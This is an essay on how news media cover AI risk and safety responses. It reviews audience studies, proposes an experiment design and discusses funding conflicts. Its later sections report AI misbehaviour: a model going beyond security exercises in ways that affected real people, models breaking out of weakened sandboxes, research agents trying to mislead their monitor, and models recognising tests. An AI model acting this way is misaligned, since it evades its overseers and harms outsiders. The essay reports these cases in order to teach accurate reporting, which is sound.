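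*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger shift among people at a Harvard book talk that combined a lecture with a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of existential risk from advanced AI rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who chose to attend are hardly typical, and a median of 50 per cent before the talk suggests that many already took the risk seriously. The question also concerned AI "developed unimpeded", so someone could give a high estimate and still believe that research and regulation will keep the danger under control. It therefore measures belief in the problem but not in responses to it. Those who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their estimates more, which supports the idea that a single article could move readers further on AI than on climate change.

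### A test that measured confidence in a response

The newest experiment is one of the few to measure belief in a response to AI risk. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms in articles, for instance as "thinking", affects readers' views. They found little or no immediate effect among the 718 people who read the articles. To check that reading could change people's views at all, they also gave a separate group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts about catastrophic risks and other serious harms, and analysed responses from 97 of them.

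After reading the packet, people had a more negative view of AI's impact on society and less confidence that testing could make AI systems safe. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 37 for the drop in confidence, meaning that the data were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. The evidence on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

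The result on testing, the figure of 37, is less secure than it looks. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, and they gave every participant the same questions in the same order. If the second set described harder tasks for a safety test, confidence would have fallen even if the packet had no effect. The people who read the other articles answered the same two sets and could have served as a comparison, but for this result the researchers looked only at changes within the Doomsday group. The drop in opinion of AI's social impact is more secure because that question was the same both times.

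If alarming coverage does lower confidence in safety testing, it can also mislead people. Someone who reads only stories about problems might conclude that testing is useless, and may then see little point in a law that requires it. Roniger's results suggest that this would reduce support for regulation somewhat, although fear would have the opposite effect. Accurate reporting on how well responses to a problem have worked could correct excessive pessimism as well as excessive optimism.

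### What nobody has tested

The table shows what the main studies compared and which outcomes they measured.

| Study | What varied | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Roniger | Fear, hope or mixed article on AI risk, or none | Perceived risk, support for regulation and a pause, intention to learn more |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Good or bad news on AI and the environment, or none; scientific or news source | Expectations of AI, support for regulation and subsidies, interest in AI products |
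| Mock articles, May 2024 | Article on AI's benefits or dangers, or a definition only | Expectations of AI, support for its development and regulation |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Progress or risk; human-like or machine-like description of a chatbot | Trust, credibility, usefulness, intention to use |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines on existential risks, immediate risks or benefits, or none | How capable AI is of causing each outcome, how likely it is and how much it would matter |
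| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages on six themes | Which message people found most and least compelling |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | Identifiable victims or statistics | Concern before and after |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or neutral language; separate Doomsday packet | Responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, confidence in testing, social impact |

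Two more studies don't fill the gap either. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* surveyed Americans and Dutch people before and after a message about existential risk. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, but it was about AI's effects on the economy.

None of these studies used a story about alignment research that meets all four criteria for solutions journalism. Roniger's hope article came closest because it described efforts to reduce the risk, but she wrote it to present them optimistically. The studies also didn't test whether readers understood how strong the evidence for a safety measure was. Hou and colleagues asked people how much testing can achieve, but their questions had no correct answer to compare people's confidence against.

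### An experiment on reporting the limits

A better experiment would compare three versions of a news story about alignment research. In an invented example, researchers have developed a test for deception in AI models. The first version, a problem story, reports only that some models deceive their users and that developers often can't tell. The second also explains how the new test works and how another laboratory could use it, and reports that it caught 80 of 100 models that the researchers had trained to deceive. The third adds two limitations to the second. When the researchers trained models to evade the test, it caught only 30 of 100, and nobody knows how well it works on models that became deceptive without being trained to deceive.

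The second version is accurate but incomplete, like the Denver story in which any city could copy the scheme. Only the third meets all four criteria. Comparing these two versions would show the effect of including the limitations. The research on hope and climate change lacks this comparison.

All three versions should have the same length, photograph and headline, perhaps "Can anyone tell when an AI is lying?" Neutral background on the technology could lengthen the shorter versions. None should include an identifiable victim or a cheerful researcher. The experimenters should also write three versions of a story about each of two or three other techniques, so that the result doesn't depend on one example.

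The experimenters should analyse the answers of everyone they assign to a version. After reading, participants would answer questions about concern before taking a quiz on how often the test fails, because the quiz might itself worry them. They would say how serious they think the risk from deceptive AI is, whether the response is sufficient, and whether companies or governments should do more. They could also send a legislator a message for or against compulsory testing, which would measure action without favouring a side.

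Quiz takers would then estimate how many models the test would catch out of 100 trained to deceive, and how many it would catch if those models had also been trained to evade it. They would also say whether anyone has shown that the test works on models that became deceptive in other ways. Each question would include the option "I can't tell from what I read".

Readers of the second version can't know that the second answer is 30, so it would be unfair to mark them down for getting it wrong. Their answers are still useful, because someone who answers 80 has applied the laboratory result to a harder case that the story never mentioned, while someone who says they can't tell has recognised the gap. Readers of the problem story haven't heard of the test, so the experimenters would describe it in a sentence just before the quiz and ask them to guess. Their guesses would show what people assume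 about a safety test when they don't know its results.

The answers matter more in combination than individually. Suppose readers of both solutions versions worry less than readers of the problem story. Readers of the third version may have good reason to be a little less worried if they know that the test misses most models trained to evade it, because a partial test is better than none. But if readers of the second version believe the test catches 80 per cent of everything and conclude that companies need do no more, the story has reassured them without good reason.

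The limitations could also make people give up on both the test and regulation. Or readers might trust the technique less and want government testing more, because they no longer think companies have the problem under control. Roniger's finding about confidence in regulation doesn't settle this, since confidence in a company's technique could reduce demand for a law, while confidence in the law would increase it. The experimenters should therefore ask separately about confidence in the technique and in the law.

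### How many readers it would take

The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect. For a comparison of the average answers of two equal groups, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = 2(a + b)² / d²

Here d is the difference in standard deviations, a reflects how strict the researchers are about false alarms, and b reflects the chance they want of detecting a real difference. The value of a is 1.96 for the usual two-sided 5 per cent threshold, and b is 0.84 for an 80 per cent chance of detection. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore require 2 × 2.80² / 0.2², or about 392 readers in each group. Brodeur and colleagues calculated 394 for the same target with a slightly more exact method.

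Three groups of that size come to 1,176 people, about as many as Roniger had. That might be enough to detect a difference in quiz answers, since leaving out the limitations could change them a lot. It would probably be too few to detect a difference in concern. The most common hopeful messages about climate change had an average effect on engagement much smaller than 0.2, and an experiment designed to detect 0.2 would usually miss it. An editor who read "no significant difference" in concern might take it as proof that the story was harmless, when the experiment had been too small to tell.

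To show that a solutions story doesn't lower concern by much, researchers have to decide in advance how large a drop would matter, then test whether the data rule it out. A reasonable limit is 0.1 standard deviations. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, that is 0.15 points, the average drop if 15 in 100 readers each lowered their answer by one point and the rest didn't change theirs.

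Because only a fall matters here, the test can be one-sided, and a becomes 1.645. An 80 per cent chance of ruling out a fall of more than 0.1 standard deviations requires 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or about 1,235 readers in each group and 3,705 in all. With groups that large, the researchers could rule out such a fall if readers of the solutions story were, on average, no more than about 0.03 standard deviations less concerned than the problem group.

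This calculation assumes that the story has no true effect on concern. If the story lowered concern by 0.03 standard deviations, a fall few people would consider important, the chance of ruling out a fall of 0.1 would drop from 80 to about 54 per cent. Researchers who expect a small fall would need more participants or a wider limit, and they should choose the limit before they see the data.

The larger sample is feasible, since Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly three times as many people through an online panel. With the larger sample, the researchers could also detect a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations between the two solutions versions, and so find out whether the paragraph on limitations changes readers' demand for action as well as what they know. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether readers still remember that the test failed on models trained to evade it,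 or only that a test exists.

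## Who supplies and pays for stories about AI responses

A reporter covering a real AI safety test has to find its limitations, which researchers can make up when they invent a test for an experiment. The people who know a real test's limitations best often work for the company that built it. What readers learn about responses to AI risk therefore depends partly on who gives reporters information and who pays for their reporting.

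### What AI coverage contains

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles about AI published from January 2022 to October 2024 on news sites in 27 countries. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to list the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned and sort them into categories, and an article could count towards more than one. Of 42,853 articles, 16,312 mentioned at least one negative effect.

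| Risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Loss of privacy, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, instructions for weapons | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

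Existential risk came up in about 7 per cent of the articles that mentioned any harm, or less than 3 per cent of all the AI articles collected. The figure leaves out some coverage of possible catastrophes, because help with building biological weapons was classed as content safety. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets.

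These shares are approximate. Allaham and colleagues compared the model's sorting of 1,060 examples with their own and found that about 15 per cent were in a plainly wrong category. They dropped six other categories, including AI governance risks, because the model missed too many examples. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers may be underrepresented.

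The same three researchers compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The share of articles on socioeconomic and environmental harms ranged from 25.1 per cent in Israel to 44.6 per cent in South Africa. American outlets also differed by political leaning, even within the same category. On the safety and failures of AI systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with guardrails that are easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote more about extinction and loss of control. The articles came from the same database and period as those in the 27-country study, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

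Neither study counted coverage of responses or recorded whom the articles quoted. An article about a technique for keeping control of advanced AI, for example, would count as coverage of existential risk, with no record that it described a response. Researchers could go back to the same articles and note whether each one describes a response, who developed it, who comments on it and whether the article mentions a limitation.

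For now, the only evidence of which AI topics the media cover most is journalists' impressions. In 2024, Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries for *From Hype to Reality*, a report for the Pulitzer Center, which trains and supports journalists. Asked which AI topics the media reported most, 68 per cent named misinformation, 51 per cent industry breakthroughs and 40 per cent regulation and governance. The journalists had volunteered for the survey, and half had never written about AI.

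Fermiano and Goerg also interviewed 12 experts, some of whom complained that existential risk overshadows harms that AI already causes. Article counts by Allaham and colleagues cast doubt on whether more articles cover existential risk than existing harms, though a few prominent articles could still have a large influence. A more useful complaint is about how reporters cover remedies. Reports on AI lawsuits sometimes give court dates and judges' statements but little about how the case affects anyone, and after a government buys an AI system, reporters rarely follow up on how well it has performed.

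### When the company is the source

The experts said that journalists often learn about AI from press releases and industry events and end up repeating companies' claims. One said that a legal scholar with something to say will struggle to find a reporter, because "the journalist is already in the company's conference". The experts also said that it is nearly impossible to verify a developer's claims independently, because companies treat the details as trade secrets.

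The journalists' own answers were less bleak, with only 31 per cent naming the technology industry's public relations as a main source of information on AI, compared with 63 per cent for news sites and 49 per cent for academic journals. These figures may understate the industry's influence, because a reporter who reads about a product on a news site may be getting the press release second-hand, and company researchers also publish academic papers.

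Allaham and colleagues value news coverage as a source on AI risk partly because journalists are structurally independent of the companies. That independence holds for an investigation that a company would have preferred to prevent, but much less for a story about a safety measure, because one company can supply almost everything in it.

An invented company, Orrin, shows how this happens. Orrin creates a risk by releasing a chatbot that will write convincing scam messages if a user words the request cleverly. Outsiders can't change the chatbot, so Orrin's own engineers build the safeguard, a second AI model that blocks answers that look like fraud. They also test it, which means they decide what requests to try and when to stop. Orrin then chooses which results to publish and on what day. Finally, its press office offers reporters an interview with the engineer who led the work, a few hours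 before anyone outside the company can read the results. A reporter with a deadline that afternoon might write:

> Orrin has added a safeguard to its chatbot to stop criminals from using it to write scam messages. A second AI model now reads every answer and blocks any that looks like fraud. "This makes our chatbot dramatically safer," said Dana Reyes, who led the work. Orrin saw a large fall in harmful answers in its own tests and will extend the safeguard to all customers this month.

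The reporter has quoted Reyes correctly and made no factual errors. The story meets the Solutions Journalism Network's first criterion, since it centres on a response and explains how it works. But it has no real evidence, because "a large fall" is vague and nobody outside Orrin has checked it. Another company would learn little from the story about how to build such a filter or what it costs to run. The story also mentions no limitations, although the filter probably blocks some honest requests, such as a bank's request for sample scam messages to train its staff.

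Adding a figure would be of limited help. Suppose Orrin reports that the filter blocked 95 per cent of harmful requests. A criminal can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The figure is also a proxy measure that Orrin chose. A reader who took it to mean that the filter stops 95 per cent of scammers would be more reassured than the evidence justifies.

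Orrin may have been completely honest. Reyes may not have thought about repeated attempts, or may have explained them in a technical report that the reporter had no time to read. Reporters shouldn't avoid company researchers, who often know more about the system than anyone else. The problem arises when the same people build the safeguard, judge it and provide the only comment on it.

Vague language makes this harder to notice. *The AI stories we tell* (2026) reports that Joanna Kao, an editor at the Pulitzer Center, argued at a conference in March 2026 that the jargon and mystique around AI often serve technology companies.

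### Solutions journalism as marketing

Critics of solutions journalism also worry that newsrooms adopt it to please audiences, advertisers and funders. For *A Trojan Horse for marketing?*, Amiel and Powers (2019) interviewed 28 journalists and editors at eight French regional news organisations in 2015 and 2016. Several belonged to companies that by then made most of their money from advertising, events and other business outside the newsroom.

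As they lost readers, several companies set up "labs" in which journalists and marketing staff looked for ways to win them back. Solutions journalism quickly became the favourite idea. Managers hoped it would increase sales, while journalists hoped it would make the newsroom matter again to companies that had stopped valuing it. Journalists had once considered it unethical to work with the marketing and advertising departments, but at least 12 of the interviewees said it was now necessary, and one called solutions journalism "just marketing".

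The reporting changed less than the way journalists talked about it. Much of what Nice-Matin, a newspaper on the Riviera, published as solutions journalism was older articles with new graphics. One, about wolves, contained the same interviews as the original. Amiel and Powers call solutions journalism a Trojan horse because it brought marketing ideas into the newsroom while appearing to renew the profession.

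In one of their examples, the head of Nice-Matin's digital newsroom described a reporter who had planned to examine how local policies affected the city's ghettos. He said the solutions approach was to do the opposite and portray someone who got out thanks to those policies. Such a portrait assumes that the policies work, which the original story would have investigated. The equivalent for Orrin would be a profile of a pensioner whom the filter saved from a scam.

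Amiel and Powers interviewed mostly journalists who had worked with the labs, in one country during a time of financial trouble. They also define solutions journalism as encouraging reporters to propose solutions, whereas the Network asks them to report on responses people have already tried. Their study is good evidence of what some newsrooms did under that name, but it doesn't show that the four criteria lead to marketing.

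The Solutions Journalism Network promotes solutions journalism as a way to raise money. From February 2020 to February 2021, it ran a project to find out whether a range of newsrooms could earn revenue from it. *Leveraging Solutions Journalism for Revenue Growth* (2021) concluded that they could, but a later Network guide for newsrooms reports that the vast majority of the money came from grants. *Reader Revenue* concedes that there is limited evidence of income directly from readers, partly because such income is hard to trace. Yet the Network's fundraising advice, *Why is asking for money different with solutions journalism?*, tells newsrooms that audiences and funders are "eager to pay".

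Jacob Nelson and Nicole Dahmen examined whom solutions journalism appeals to in *Appealing to News Audiences or News Funders?* They summarized their argument in the subtitle of a related 2022 conference paper, *What do news audiences want?*: "In the absence of metrics, journalists listen to funders". If they are right, a newsroom might take a foundation's enthusiasm for solutions stories as a sign that readers want them, although the evidence about what readers want is weak.

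In *Solutions-Oriented Fundraising*, the Network tells newsrooms that funders may also see a chance to "advance their commercial interests or social impact objectives" with an outlet's audience. It adds that some newsrooms have persuaded businesses to underwrite solutions stories without giving up editorial independence. An AI company that underwrote a series on AI safety would have an obvious interest in its content.

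Defenders of solutions journalism can reply that the four criteria exist to prevent this. A story fails the evidence criterion if it repeats a sponsor's claims and the limitations criterion if it leaves out what went wrong. The Network also rejects stories that quote only the organisation behind the response, which would rule out the Orrin story. This is a good answer to the charge that the method is inherently marketing, and it gives editors grounds for refusing a story that a sponsor favours.

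The reply is weaker as a description of what newsrooms do. Almost half of the published stories that Miller and colleagues analysed mentioned no limitation, even though the Network had screened them. The criteria also apply to each story separately, so a sponsor could pay for ten careful stories about chatbot filters, each with figures and limitations, and none about a law that would make AI companies compensate fraud victims. Each story would meet the criteria, but together they would suggest that filters are the main response available.

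### Charities that pay for AI reporting

Charitable foundations are a growing source of money for journalism. In a survey by Media Impact Funders (2023) and its partners, more than half of the foundations had increased their journalism grants over the previous five years. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism trains reporters and places them in newsrooms. Its 2025 fellowship offered a $50,000 stipend and a nine-month placement at outlets such as the Guardian, Bloomberg and TIME.

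A member of its staff, writing in a personal capacity, argued for such funding in *The Case for Journalism on AI*. Outlets that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for long investigations, and the subject is hard to learn on the job. A colleague estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time, and roughly 100 part-time. Yet a single investigation can matter. After Vox reported on OpenAI's restrictive non-disclosure agreements, the company promptly changed them. The essay acknowledges that an article's impact is usually hard to measure.

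If the estimate was roughly right, there were too few specialists to check what companies said about their own safety work. A reporter with nine months to learn the subject is more likely to notice the difference between 95 per cent of requests and 95 per cent of scammers. These are strong reasons to fund that time, whoever provides the money.

The concern is that funders may have their own views about AI risk. According to the essay, grantmakers value one more AI journalist above one more researcher in AI policy or technical alignment. In making that comparison, they seem to judge journalism by how much it helps make AI safe. That is a reasonable goal for a charity, but a reporter has to be free to find that a danger is smaller than the charity believes or that the charity's preferred response doesn't work.

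Foundation funding could bias coverage in either direction. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe might make coverage more alarming by favouring reporters who share its fear. If it also funded alignment research, it would have an interest in flattering stories about that research, which would make coverage more reassuring.

Funders can have this influence without giving orders. In *Foundation funding and the boundaries of journalism*, Scott, Bunce and Wright (2018) concluded from their research on international news that foundation money significantly affects how journalists work. A funder's views can also shape its idea of good journalism. The Tarbell essay originally criticised the media for articles that dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. A reader objected that support for journalism should not depend on such views, and the staff member agreed that sceptical coverage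 was legitimate.

As safeguards, the essay offers the principles that journalism should start with questions rather than answers and that people who want to promote a particular solution may be better suited to other work. It also says that Tarbell doesn't claim to know what society should do about advanced AI. Placing fellows at established outlets should also help, since their editors have their own standards.

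Readers can check a written policy more easily than a newsroom's good intentions, especially if the policy names the donors, bars them from choosing stories or seeing them before publication, and explains what happens when a reporter covers another project funded by the same donor. Media Impact Funders found that more newsrooms needed written policies on disclosing donors and handling conflicts of interest.

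Newsrooms without charitable funding have conflicts of interest too. The experts whom Fermiano and Goerg interviewed mostly believed that media outlets, and many of the specialists those outlets quote, have financial ties to large technology companies. This was their impression rather than a count of actual ties, but a newspaper that sells advertising to an AI company has as much to disclose as one with a grant from a foundation concerned about AI risk.

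### Checking a story about a safeguard

To improve the Orrin story, a reporter could start by looking for an evaluator outside the company. An outside evaluator may not be independent, so the reporter should find out and report who paid for the evaluation, who chose the tests, how much access Orrin gave and whether Orrin could have stopped publication. An outside firm's confirmation of the results means little if the firm only reran Orrin's own tests.

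Where there is no evaluator, reporters can sometimes test a system themselves. The *AI Accountability Reporting Guide* from GIJN, an international network of investigative journalists, describes how the news site Rest of World analysed 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found crude national and cultural stereotypes. In the Philippines, investigative reporters collected thousands of price quotes from the ride-hailing app Grab and found that it always charged fees meant for busy hours. Both investigations exposed harms, but the same approach can show whether a response works. With help from a fraud specialist, a reporter could send Orrin's chatbot the same few hundred requests before and after the filter is added, including some honest requests to see how many the filter blocks.

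The story also needs a critic who has read the work. One expert told Fermiano and Goerg that some reporters call for a quick explanation of why something is bad, because they know they should be worried but don't know why. Such a quotation makes the story look balanced, but readers learn nothing from it about the safeguard. It is better to send Orrin's technical report to the critic, allow a day or two, and ask what the tests left out and what result would convince them. Even if the story then runs after everyone else's, it will contain something the others don't.

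Disclosure should cover the people quoted as well as the newsroom. Readers should know if Orrin funds a quoted critic's laboratory, or if the foundation that pays the reporter also pays the critic. Even with disclosure, readers can't tell how much the money influenced anyone, so it doesn't make up for missing evidence.

People affected by a measure often know things that its designers don't. GIJN cites a story from India about a facial recognition app that officials used when handing out emergency food rations. The app failed to recognise some pregnant and nursing women because their faces had changed since the government took their photographs. For the Orrin story, a reporter could ask fraud victims whether the scams they receive have changed, and ask customers what the filter has wrongly blocked.

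Building a filter can also affect workers, because a company may need people to read and label harmful material. Fermiano and Goerg describe low-paid workers in Kenya who moderated violent and abusive content for AI tools, suffered lasting psychological distress and received too little support. If Orrin's filter depends on similar work, the harm to those workers is one of its drawbacks, and a reporter who speaks only to the engineers will probably miss it.

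## Reporting alignment research and technical progress

Fraud happens every day and banks keep count of it, so a reporter can eventually find out whether a filter like Orrin's has helped. Alignment researchers mostly want to prevent things that have never happened, such as people losing control of an AI system. Until the day a technique is needed, the number of such catastrophes would be zero whether the technique worked perfectly or was useless.

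The systems that worry researchers most may not exist yet, so researchers test the models they have and count failures they can provoke safely, such as lies told under pressure. These counts are proxy measures, like the college places in Yonkers. Anyone could check the Yonkers proxy a year later by asking how many students were still enrolled, but there is no comparable check for a model's honesty score.

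When Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built, according to the company's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) suggests asking what the researchers behind any such result measured and what claims that supports.

### From a test score to a lower risk

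Results in alignment research can support claims of very different strength, and each stronger claim needs evidence of its own.

| What the evidence covers | What a reporter may write | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of a small model | "The technique reduced measured deception in small models" | Whether it works in the models people use |
| Tests of a deployed model | "The model broke the rules less often in tests than" a named earlier model | How it behaves in real work |
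| Conduct outside tests | "Monitors recorded fewer incidents per million tasks" | How many incidents nobody noticed, and how the model would behave in rare situations |
| Risk of catastrophe | "The company judges the risk to be lower", with its reasons | Whether the judgement is right |

Researchers like small models because they are cheap to train and anyone can download them. But a small model may be incapable of the failure that matters. It can state a falsehood, but it is unlikely to keep up a deception through a week of complicated work, so training it to stop stating falsehoods provides little evidence about how to prevent sustained deception.

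Good test scores can also fail to predict what a deployed model does next. In June 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos 5 roughly comparable to the earlier Opus 4.8 in tests of behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then ran 43 security exercises in which Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and some of its usual safeguards were off. In nine, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

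Safety tests can also make a model look worse than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Reporters therefore shouldn't assume that test scores always overstate a model's safety, only that they may not match its behavior in real use.

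Tests that find no failures may still miss rare ones. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and reported "no confirmed instances". A reporter should keep that wording, because "the models do not sabotage research" is a much bigger claim. If testers see no failures in *n* independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. With 300 such runs, that is 1 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and even those would only cover situations like the ones in the test.

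Any claim that the risk of catastrophe has fallen is a judgement, and the reporter should say whose it is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its risk rating on eight main claims, including that the expected harm from known faults is low and that safeguards would probably limit catastrophic harm. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Three reviewers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, checked part of this argument in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They disclose that they worked only from the report, so their review is a useful outside check on the reasoning but does not include new tests. They also disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it made no redactions.

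### AI agents that beat 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported that AI agents had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, and that the agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 human researchers. This is progress on a real problem, but it would be very easy to report badly.

The response automates part of alignment research. It targeted ten kinds of misbehaviour, including giving in to a user's mistaken belief, stating something the model "knows" to be false, and revealing personal information. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one processor, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could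 read one another's results, and they repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours. A monitor, also an AI model, rejected methods that used the test questions or copied answers from a stronger model.

For evidence, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

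If a model tells the truth in 60 of 100 tests before training and in 90 afterwards, the method has closed 75 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents worked on three to five sets of tests for each failure, and a method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on any one set. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced almost every failure in longer simulated conversations.

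That is strong evidence for the claim in the first row of the table. The most quotable figure, from Anthropic's public summary, is that the agents closed 85 per cent of the "deception safety gap", against 20 per cent for the human researchers. That figure refers to scores on a chosen set of tests, for a model with about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The leading commercial models are far more capable. Someone who sees only the 85 per cent figure could easily conclude that AI has solved most of the problem of deceptive AI.

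The summary also reports fixes that worked "without degrading capabilities", while the paper uses the more cautious phrase "largely preserving". Chen and colleagues tested only mathematics, college-level knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and they acknowledge that the methods may have harmed something else. Anthropic's research blog titled the work *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "Reliably" and adds "Well-characterized", meaning that researchers already know how to measure these failures. A reporter should use the paper's wording.

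The comparison with human researchers makes the best headline and needs the most careful reporting. The 28 researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to test and revise it. The agents could test and revise theirs, and the winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably contributed to its result. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either failed the check on capabilities or brought no improvement, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. It would be accurate, and still newsworthy, to report that agents that could test and revise their methods beat researchers who could not.

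The story has plenty of insight for other laboratories. The code is public, and an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Starting an agent from a human's idea did not improve its results. Training against one set of tests did not improve results on others, so a laboratory copying the approach needs several good tests of the same failure. Much of the human work moves from inventing methods to deciding what to measure.

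Chen and colleagues call their tests "only proxies" for misbehaviour in deployed models, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. Their monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some had tried to mislead the monitor. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. The figure includes only the cases the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues expect a more determined agent to be harder to catch.

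One early trial used a model closer to those that people use. An agent running on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, which after about 60 hours scored 65 per cent in an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. This is promising, particularly because the agent used only about 2,400 training examples. But the agent had used the same kind of audit to improve the model, and nobody deployed the version it trained.

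### What the agents are bad at

The story should also include another result from the same month. The agents did well at a task in which every attempt was scored, but much of alignment research has no such score. A researcher preparing for failures in future systems has to decide which project is worth months of work before anyone knows how it will turn out.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models judge research proposals. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their ratings. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart, and asked AI models which proposal in each pair was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree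 77 per cent of the time.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents' abilities.

A low score doesn't prove bad judgement, however, because the "right" answers are researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. A model's choice could occasionally be right even when it differs from the researchers'. The test does show that models' choices don't yet match those of experts, which is a reason not to let models choose research directions unsupervised.

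Together, the two studies support a better story than either does alone, which is that AI agents can speed up work on failures people know how to measure, but people still have to decide what else to worry about. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that if laboratories ignore this difference, automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. Human reviewers might miss the agents' mistakes on questions where there is no other check on the answer. This is an argument about the future and not a finding, but it explains why progress on ten measurable failures might not carry over to the ones that matter most.

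### Fewer than what?

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is open to everyone, but lacks some of the safeguards on biology and cybersecurity (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In one safety test, the company gave models tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and counted how often they used files or login details from outside it. Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, though whether that is a big improvement depends on the baseline.

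| Earlier model | Its rate | Fall in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 35.9 | 92% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.2 | 6% |

Both calculations are correct. The 92 per cent fall shows that Anthropic's newest model does far less of something Mythos 5 did often. The 6 per cent fall, from 3.3 to 3.1 per cent, shows that the new model behaves about as well on this test as another recent model. That smaller fall may be chance, because testers would need about 120,000 independent scenarios for each model to distinguish the two rates reliably.

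Mythos 5 is also a baseline that would make almost any successor look good. Anthropic and the UK institute both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A reporter with room for only one comparison should usually choose the best earlier model, because that shows whether the state of the art has improved. A reporter with room for two should include Mythos 5 as well, and ask for the figure for Mythos 5.1, which came in between.

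Headline writers tend to leave out the baseline. Pogorelec's headline mentions "less sandbox-breaking behavior", and Kovacs's is *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026), but neither names the model used for comparison. Kovacs's summary does mention that the tests were controlled.

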